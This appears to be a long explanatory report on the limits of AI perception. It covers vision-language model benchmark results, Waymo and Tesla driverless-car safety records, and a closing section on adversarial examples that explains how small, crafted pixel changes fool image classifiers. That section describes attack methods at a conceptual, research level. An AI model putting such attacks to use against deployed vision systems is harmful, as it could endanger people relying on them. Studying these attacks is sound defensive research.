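Detail could therefore get lost in the encoder. The encoder usually processes a picture once, without the question, so it encodes a tangle of ropes the same way whether the user asks about their color or the path of one rope. A person asked about the path would follow the rope with their eyes. Many encoders also learned by matching pictures to captions, which rarely describe the exact course of a line. Wang and colleagues suspect that the patches themselves cause the problem, since cutting a long, thin line into squares breaks it up.

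Detail could also get lost later, in the reasoning. A model works through a problem by writing text, so its intermediate results have to fit into words, which can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a boundary. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, call this the "verbalization bottleneck". The picture's vectors remain available throughout the reasoning, however, so their account goes too far in saying that models translate the whole picture into language first. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, point out that a model that encodes a picture once could still return to different parts of it while reasoning, though only experiments can show whether models do this.

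### Puzzles for young children

Chen and colleagues released their BabyVision benchmark in January 2026. They modeled its 388 questions on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and almost none requires knowledge. In one, the solver traces tangled lines to match a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. In others, the solver picks the piece that fills a gap in a honeycomb or counts the blocks in a stack, including the hidden ones. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

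Gemini failed the bin puzzle because it switched to another line at a crossing. It described the cup's line as curving down, forming the outermost path on the left and running along the bottom to the green bin, but the line led to the blue bin. Nothing in its fluent description revealed the mistake.

The comparison with children is weaker than headlines suggest. The children, 20 in each of four age groups from a single school, took only a 20-question version of BabyVision. Three-year-olds scored about 40%, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, even though Chen and colleagues write that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. Gemini scored about 45%, slightly more than the three-year-olds, but most other models did much worse. A six-year-old's level also depends heavily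 on the puzzles, since children of about that age scored 65% on BabyVision's short version and 95% on KidVis.

Models also differed greatly. On one set of line-following puzzles, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while most of the others scored zero. Gemini's score would be hard to explain if something common to all vision-language models made line-following impossible. Counting blocks was difficult for every model. Gemini scored 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

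Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments related to the verbalization bottleneck. In the first, they trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and mazes fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They explain that this training mainly improves written reasoning, which helps least on tasks where words are least useful. That is plausible, but a failure to improve after 1,400 examples is weak evidence about what would happen after a million.

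In their other experiment, they asked image generators to draw the solution onto the picture. If words were the main problem, drawing should have helped most with mazes. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 puzzles, and none of the three tested drew a correct route through any maze. A generator has to draw accurately as well as see, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the written ones. Still, the results suggest that words aren't the whole problem.

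### Whether larger models see better

Wang and colleagues compared different sizes of the same models and found what they call a "Scaling Law Paradox". Qwen3-VL scored 34.3 on KidVis with 4 billion parameters, 38.6 with 8 billion and 36.3 with 30 billion. InternVL3.5, another open model, rose only from 31.7 to 33.8 between 4 billion and 38 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a powerful language model overanalyzes simple pictures and conclude that basic perception seems to require a new design.

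The 2.3-point drop in Qwen's score is poor evidence for this, because KidVis has 500 questions and chance alone can easily move a score by two points. The 30-billion-parameter version also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 8-billion version does, so it isn't clearly the larger model. On BabyVision, Qwen3-VL did improve with size, though slowly, from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion.

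A more serious problem is that these comparisons mostly scale the language model. Nearly all the extra parameters in a larger Qwen model are there, while the image encoder stays about the same size. The results show that enlarging the language model does little to improve vision, but they don't show what would happen if developers also scaled the encoder and its training images. OpenAI's models did improve between generations, with the KidVis score rising from 40 for GPT-4o to 67 for GPT-5.

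### Tests designed to resist models

ZeroBench is a set of 100 questions intended to be impossible for the models of its time. All twenty models on the early leaderboard scored zero on their first attempt. One question shows a menu photographed from an awkward position and asks for the total price of ordering one of everything. Another asks the solver to count the dumbbells in a gym, add up the weights of those between 5 and 15 pounds, do similar sums for the kettlebells and add all the results. These are not children's puzzles, and the leaderboard gives no human score.

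Weak perception is enough to produce a score of zero, even if a model is not completely unable to do the task. The designers also split the questions into 334 smaller steps, about 3.4 per question, and the best model got 24.3% of the steps right. If a model has a 24.3% chance at each step and needs all of them, its chance of answering a whole question is 0.243^3.4, or about 0.8%, which is roughly one correct answer in 100.

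ActiveVision (Zhang et al., July 2026) tests the lost-detail hypothesis more directly. Its 17 tasks are designed so that no short description of the picture contains the answer. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 40 coordinates and 190 distances between pairs. For each puzzle, a program draws random shapes or curves, which determine the correct answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph, so that tangled curves become ropes on driftwood and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. Unlike adversarial examples, the pictures were not tuned to fool a particular model.

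Some of the 85 puzzles require scanning the whole picture, for instance to count the closed loops in a tangle. Others involve following a rope and listing the labels along it in order, or comparing two panels to find the cells that differ. Three people, working without tools, averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. GPT-5.5, the best model, solved nine (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the pictures, GPT-5.5 still solved two.

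Models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any of the ordered paths. Small errors adding up don't fully explain this, because a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a six-step path 53% of the time. In two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences when it answered without reasoning. At medium or higher reasoning effort it missed all of them, because it reported no differences in nearly every puzzle.

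Extra reasoning did little for the overall score either. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost almost a hundredfold, but only increased the number of solved puzzles from two to nine. The hypothesis predicts something like this, since reasoning can't restore detail missing from its input.

### Looking again with code

By July 2026, some models scored close to adults on BabyVision. That month the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model with a table of test scores, which ProPakistani reproduced. Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, compared with 94.1% for adults. However, all the models in that comparison could run Python code, while those tested in January had worked without it, so the increase reflects both better models and a new tool.

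Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports ZeroBench scores with and without Python. The models in its table scored between 17% and 23% without Python and between 34% and 46% with it. These are pass@5 scores, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would pass 41% of the time, so someone who asks only once will get the right answer much less often than these scores. Still, the best pass@5 score on the early leaderboard was 7%, so models had improved substantially even without Python.

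A model can use Python to take a second look at part of a picture by cropping and enlarging it, so that the encoder processes it again. Code can also replace looking, for example by counting the separate regions of a given color. Zhang and colleagues let three models, all of which also appear in Moonshot's table, write and run their own code on ActiveVision.

| | BabyVision, with Python | ActiveVision, without tools | ActiveVision, with code |
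|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| People, without tools | 94.1% | 96.1% | – |

Code helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. It helped less with following paths, where Fable 5 solved 10 of 25 puzzles and the other two models solved four between them. None of the three models counted the tangled loops correctly. Fable 5 took about 14 minutes and $7.63 of computation per puzzle.

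In one task, writing code wasn't enough for GPT-5.5 to count the enclosed areas in a network of lines on a cobbled surface. For a connected network, the number of enclosed areas equals lines minus junctions plus one, so the right answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5 applied the formula correctly, but the color filter it wrote didn't reliably distinguish the lines from the cracks between the stones, so it counted 67 lines and 56 junctions and answered 12. It had also drawn its results onto the picture, where a person could have seen the mistake at a glance.

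Newer models have improved on practical tasks. In an Epoch AI test reported in IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, models compare photographs of IKEA furniture with the instructions and look for assembly mistakes. The leading model scored 28% in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, using Python and a zoom tool, scored 80% in September 2026. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* has models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Gemini 4 Carbon equaled the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Some of the progress doesn't depend on tools. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate an item on a crowded computer screen, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

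It was still easy to find pictures that the same models got wrong. In October 2026 Scale Labs and the startup Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about scenes and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room holds unspoken authority. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, according to the Russian-language report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The developers attributed 94% of the models' errors to missed visual cues and only 5% to faulty logic, though the two are hard to separate in questions about authority. Longer reasoning didn't help, and cropping the pictures helped very little.

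A model can inspect an image many times and still miss the relevant part. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on scientific images and gives them tools for inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were nearly the same, at 60% and 59% respectively.

### Puzzles that fit into symbols

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves and seeing what changes. Models' scores rose much faster on it than on the harder picture tests, from below 1% to 100%, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

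ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's immediate predecessor turned each game into a compact notation of its own. "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was a plan for moving two mechanisms, identified by their color numbers, and "rotate=(49,18)" recorded the position of a button. In the adapted set-up, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

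The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On the same games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one, so the difference came from memory rather than vision.

An ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors, so 4,096 numbers describe it without losing any detail. ActiveVision's ropes and shorelines have no such description. The lost-detail hypothesis predicts that models will master the first kind of puzzle before the second, and they did. But developers also had more reason to work on ARC-AGI-3, a prominent benchmark whose score OpenAI cited near the top of a launch announcement. The contrast therefore supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish that lost detail caused the difference.

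### A series of repairs or one missing ability

On an optimistic reading, the limit is an engineering problem, and models do well on each test once developers work on the ability it measures. The best BabyVision score rose from 50% to 90% in six months, and models now score above zero on ZeroBench. New tests that models fail are weak evidence against this view, since designers will be able to find such tasks until models match people at everything.

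Sceptics reply that the new tests keep exposing the same missing ability. In July 2026, models that scored 81–91% on BabyVision scored 2–11% on ActiveVision, although both tests involve following lines, counting shapes and spotting differences. If the models had learned to follow lines in general, more of the skill should have carried over from drawings to photographs of ropes.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models had help from Python on BabyVision, and ActiveVision often requires a complete list where BabyVision accepts a single choice. But the models did poorly on ActiveVision even with code, and without it they lost the path almost at once. The sceptics have the better explanation of how the models of mid-2026 see without code. This doesn't show that the limit is structural, because more training of the same kind might still remove it.

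Researchers could settle this by training a model on larger and larger sets of rope pictures, which ActiveVision's programs can generate in any quantity needed, and then testing it on rivers, wires and blood vessels without letting it use code. If its errors on the unfamiliar pictures kept falling toward the human level, the limit would be an engineering problem. If it mastered ropes but stopped improving on rivers, it would have learned only about ropes. The clock experiment by Fu and colleagues was a small version of this test, and its result looked more like the second outcome, because extra training helped much less on clocks with redrawn hands.

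Researchers could also find out where the detail disappears by training a small network to read the answer directly from the encoder's vectors. If the network succeeded, the encoder must have kept the detail and the language model must have failed to use it. They could then give the same training to a second model that can re-encode any part of the picture at each step of its reasoning. If only that model learned to follow rivers, the barrier would come from encoding a picture once, and developers could remove it without giving up neural networks.

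## Rare events and the evidence from driverless cars

Designers of picture puzzles choose tasks that models fail, so low scores don't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use. Driverless cars provide better evidence, because nobody chooses the situations they meet and US companies have to report their crashes. Neural networks in these cars interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path. The largest US operator is Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they have driven past stopped school buses, through floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction.

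### The long tail and distribution shift

Most driving consists of a few kinds of situation, such as following another car or waiting at a light. The long tail is the many other kinds, each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, from a mattress on the road to a funeral procession, and a car meets each of them once in a million miles on average. The car then meets an odd situation about every 100 miles.

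Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations a system was trained on and the mix it meets in use. If situations of kind i make up a share pᵢ of the training data and a share qᵢ of actual use, a shift occurs when pᵢ and qᵢ differ for some i. The long tail causes trouble even without a shift, because a limited sample will miss many of the rarest kinds. A shift can also involve common situations, such as snow in Detroit for a car trained only in Phoenix. Driving another million miles in Phoenix would add some rare situations to the training data, but it would not add snow.

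Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much of the tail is still unseen. If a record contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about N₁/N. For example, if a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, and 40 of them were the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%. This works because any event taken out of the record would look new compared with the rest only if its kind had occurred once. That is true of 40 events in 1,000, and the next event should look new about as often. The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so it fails after a distribution shift, or if an attacker creates unusual situations on purpose.

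The chance of meeting a new kind of event falls as the driving record grows, but it can fall slowly. Suppose the second most common kind of event is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. The chance of a new kind then falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of events recorded, so halving it takes four times as much driving. The chance never reaches zero, so new kinds keep appearing.

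### How many miles show that a car is safe

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without a death therefore has a death rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 250 million miles. A hundred cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need 25 years to cover that distance. To show that its death rate is at most half the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 500 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would have to drive about 395 million miles to show that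 its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Waymo publishes comparisons for more frequent outcomes, such as injuries, but no separate one for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

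### The structural argument

Some critics think that driverless cars face a structural barrier. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Rare situations never run out. However far a fleet has driven, it will meet kinds of situation that are missing from its training data.
2. Systems that learn from examples fail in situations unlike their examples.
3. So a car that relies on such a system will keep failing, however many miles it has learned from.
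4. A car that keeps failing is not safe enough to drive without supervision.
5. So more miles will never be enough.

Rare situations probably never run out, but safety depends on how often the car meets them and how much harm follows. The rate per mile can keep falling even if new kinds keep appearing. The fourth step would also rule out human drivers, who keep failing too.

Learned systems don't always fail in unfamiliar situations. A car doesn't have to know what a mattress is to avoid one, because its sensors show something solid in the lane and braking is usually safe. Failure is more plausible when the right response depends on understanding the situation. A system that doesn't understand what a row of cones means may mistake a closed lane for an open one. A teenager with a few dozen hours of driving practice knows what cones are for, even though they have also met few of these situations.

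The remaining part of the argument is a prediction that driverless cars will keep failing too often or too harmfully to be safe, and this can be tested against the companies' records.

### The safety record

These are Waymo's figures through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
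| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, this amounts to about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Among collisions with other vehicles, Waymo's advantage was largest at intersections, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes. It was smallest, at 48% fewer, in front-to-rear collisions, where a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

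Waymo builds the human baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centers have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

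The baseline also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Neither Waymo's data nor the baseline includes much driving in snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, checked the crash reports independently. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read each report and kept only the 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Many people don't report crashes that they should, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

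IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 76% less often in Phoenix, but 4% more often in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin result is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers in the four cities averaged about 4 crashes per million miles, or about two over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

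The 87% reduction in Austin and Atlanta is also evidence about distribution shift. The system was developed mainly in Phoenix and California, and its safety carried over to both new cities. However, Waymo had mapped them before it opened there, so they were not entirely unfamiliar.

### School buses, floods and construction zones

In September 2025 Waymo cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to a recent software release that had changed how its cars predict what others will do. The cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software and had installed the fix by November 17. School buses are common and the cars had handled them correctly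 before the new release, so the long tail of rare events doesn't explain this failure well.

Violations continued after the fix. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, according to the US accident investigator NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the software update was not a total fix because each bus scenario is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the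 fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), while Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This made the cars safer but didn't improve their ability to handle floods.

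Construction zones on freeways have been the most persistent problem. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones on a single day, because the software either didn't recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on June 25.

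Despite the fix, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo then further restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on November 9. Another car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and was still working on a remedy on November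 20.

These incidents are the best evidence for the claim that learned systems fail in unfamiliar situations. The June update was meant to make cars better at recognizing construction zones, but four months later cars were again failing to recognize closed lanes. The recall report on the earlier cases doesn't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, though, so the failure rate could have fallen substantially between spring and fall. The later failures show that the fix was incomplete, but they don't show that further fixes of the same kind would fail.

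### Why averages and surprises can disagree

Waymo's low crash rates don't contradict California's ban, partly because the two concern different roads. The company's comparison covers only surface streets, and it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. The move to freeways was a distribution shift, and the 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't measure how well the cars handled it.

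Even on the same roads, a car can be safe on average and still do strange things regularly. Suppose a fleet meets a confusing situation once every 10,000 miles and handles one in ten of them badly, and one in a hundred of those mistakes injures someone. The fleet would make 10 such mistakes per million miles, but they would cause only 0.1 injury crashes, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If it drove 4 million miles a week, people could film 40 mistakes every week. The fleet would also avoid many of the ordinary crashes that people cause by speeding, drinking or looking at their phones.

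A growing fleet also meets surprises more often. Suppose the number of new kinds of situation per mile falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the fleet's total mileage. If total and weekly mileage both quadruple, the fleet meets half as many new kinds per mile but twice as many per week. Crashes have followed a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile was falling.

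Mistakes by driverless cars also come in clusters, because every car runs much the same software. Seven Waymos misread a row of cones on the same day, whereas one person's misreading doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. But shared software also means that one good update can correct the whole fleet.

Rare failures still matter when the average crash rate is low. None of the 11 cars that entered closed lanes in October and November hit anyone, but 11 cases without a collision are consistent with a risk as high as about one in four per case. A single crash into a road crew could kill several people. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioning that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its past miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. The faulty school-bus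 release is an example of such a change.

### What the sensors can record

Some failures could come from missing information, which no amount of training can restore. A camera records color and brightness but not distance. Two cameras can estimate distance from the difference between their views. If they are B meters apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object Z meters away appears shifted by fB/Z pixels between the two pictures. A one-pixel error in measuring that shift changes the distance estimate by about Z²/(fB) meters. With B = 0.3 and f = 2,000, the error is about 4 meters for an object 50 meters away and 17 meters for one 100 meters away. A neural network can also estimate distance from the known size of familiar objects, but this helps least with unfamiliar ones.

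Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of a laser pulse, so its error grows little with distance, and it works in the dark. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and heavy rain, and it also measures an object's speed. Neither can read a sign or see the color of a traffic light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore argues that safe driving at scale requires cameras, lidar and radar.

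Tesla relies on cameras alone. They are cheap enough to put in every car it sells, and human drivers show that driving by sight is possible. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that its results show "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras". Critics reply that sun, fog and snow can blind cameras. They can blind people too, so matching human drivers is a weaker test of Tesla's approach than matching Waymo.

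Tesla's early results were poor. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) estimates that its robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles by January 2026, with a safety monitor on board for nearly all of those miles. Its later results look much better. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes the company's report on 3.1 million miles driven between January and October 2026 with no employee in the car. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

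If Tesla's estimate is right, a fleet with the human rate would have had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injuries, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. But the count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. The other zeros are less informative. Tesla expected human drivers to hit only 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists, so a fleet no better than people would have had a 59% chance of hitting none. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, far too few to settle whether cameras are enough in bad weather. At the average rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance. The service also operates mostly at low speeds and avoids highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

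Better sensors would not have prevented most of Waymo's known failures. In three cases, the cars failed to use information that their sensors had already supplied. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the car in Austin had stopped for the bus. In the third case, in May 2026, a Waymo obeyed a police officer's signal to stop. After passing traffic hid the officer from view, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software had not kept the instruction in memory.

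### Rare cases from maps and simulators

Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data because some situations are so rare, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). Tesla's supervised system had passed that distance by October, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), but its driverless service still operated only in parts of a few cities. Waymo had a strong safety record with far fewer miles on real roads. The number of miles driven is therefore a poor guide to how well a system handles rare situations.

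Waymo gets many of its rare cases from simulation, where its software drives tens of billions of miles. Engineers can take an event that happens once in 100 million miles, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes, and run thousands of variations. The simulation needs to be closed-loop, meaning that other vehicles react when the simulated car brakes or swerves, which they can't do in a replayed recording. A simulator still can't show how often an event happens on real roads, and it can leave out situations that nobody thought to include.

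Detailed maps also reduce the number of surprises. A car with a map of the lanes and stop signs can devote more of its computing power to what has changed. Waymo can also add planned road closures to its maps before its cars reach them, which was part of its response to the construction-zone failures. But maps help least when a road has just changed, and some closures are unplanned.

### The missed dates

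In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for commercial ride services by 2021, and Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but neither happened. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about four years, enough for a million trips a day. In November 2026 it was providing just over half a million trips a week, about a fourteenth of that rate. In 2019 Musk forecast more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but in October 2026 the Texas register listed 970.

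The long tail helps explain why such forecasts were so wrong. A prototype that handles common situations can look impressive in a demonstration after relatively little driving. If the rate of new situations then falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of experience, going from one surprise every thousand miles to one every million takes a million times as much experience. Companies shortened the process with maps, simulators, better models and limits on where the cars could go, but it still took years longer than they promised.

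Recent targets have been closer, though still optimistic. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Musk told investors Tesla's robotaxis would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. But at that point the service was operating only in Austin, with a more limited version in the San Francisco Bay Area. In February 2026 Mawakana said that Waymo would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. With six weeks left, it was a little over halfway to that target.

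## Small changes that fool image classifiers

Attackers can make AI models fail deliberately, and researchers have studied such attacks most thoroughly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The best classifiers label 99.5% of its unaltered test pictures correctly, but an ordinary classifier's accuracy can fall to zero when an attacker can change the pictures slightly.

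A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high and has three color values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Under the usual limit, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest, and a person usually still sees the same cat or ship. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The attacker also knows all of the model's parameters.

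Researchers cannot try every change within this limit, so they estimate robust accuracy by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counting the pictures that the model still labels correctly. A better attack might fool the model on some of those pictures, so the estimate can be too high but not too low. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published defenses. In its late-2020 edition, an ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.00% on attacked ones. Four of the published defenses also scored below 2% on attacked pictures.

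### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to simple addition. Take a single-layer perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the total in the same direction, so it moves by

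3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Random noise of the same size raises some inputs and lowers others without regard to the weights, so most of its effects cancel. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.02

The chosen change has about 55 times as much effect on the classifier as the noise, although it doesn't change any pixel by more than the noise does. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 390 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three inputs per pixel. This is why a classifier can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on one that looks clean.

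Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build neural networks, which aren't linear overall, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They tested this with an attack that needs very little computation. It uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then changes all the pixels in those directions in a single step, each by the maximum allowed. On handwritten digits, with a much looser limit of a quarter of the brightness range, one network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered pictures.

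The success of such a crude attack supports the linear account, but the account's main assumption is too strong. Many networks are made of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the assumption is that a picture and its attacked version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. Small changes can still add up along such a path if neighboring pieces slope in similar directions, so this result weakens the account but does not refute it.

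### Fragile patterns that predict the right answer

Tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but that doesn't explain why training would produce a network that responds to patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that these patterns really do help predict the correct label. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network will use the texture along with ears and tails. But an attacker can reverse the texture without changing any pixel by more than the limit.

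Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from the fragile patterns alone:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and picked another class at random, such as cat.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network labeled it a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set, so that to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong.
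4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Only the small alterations usefully linked the training pictures to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

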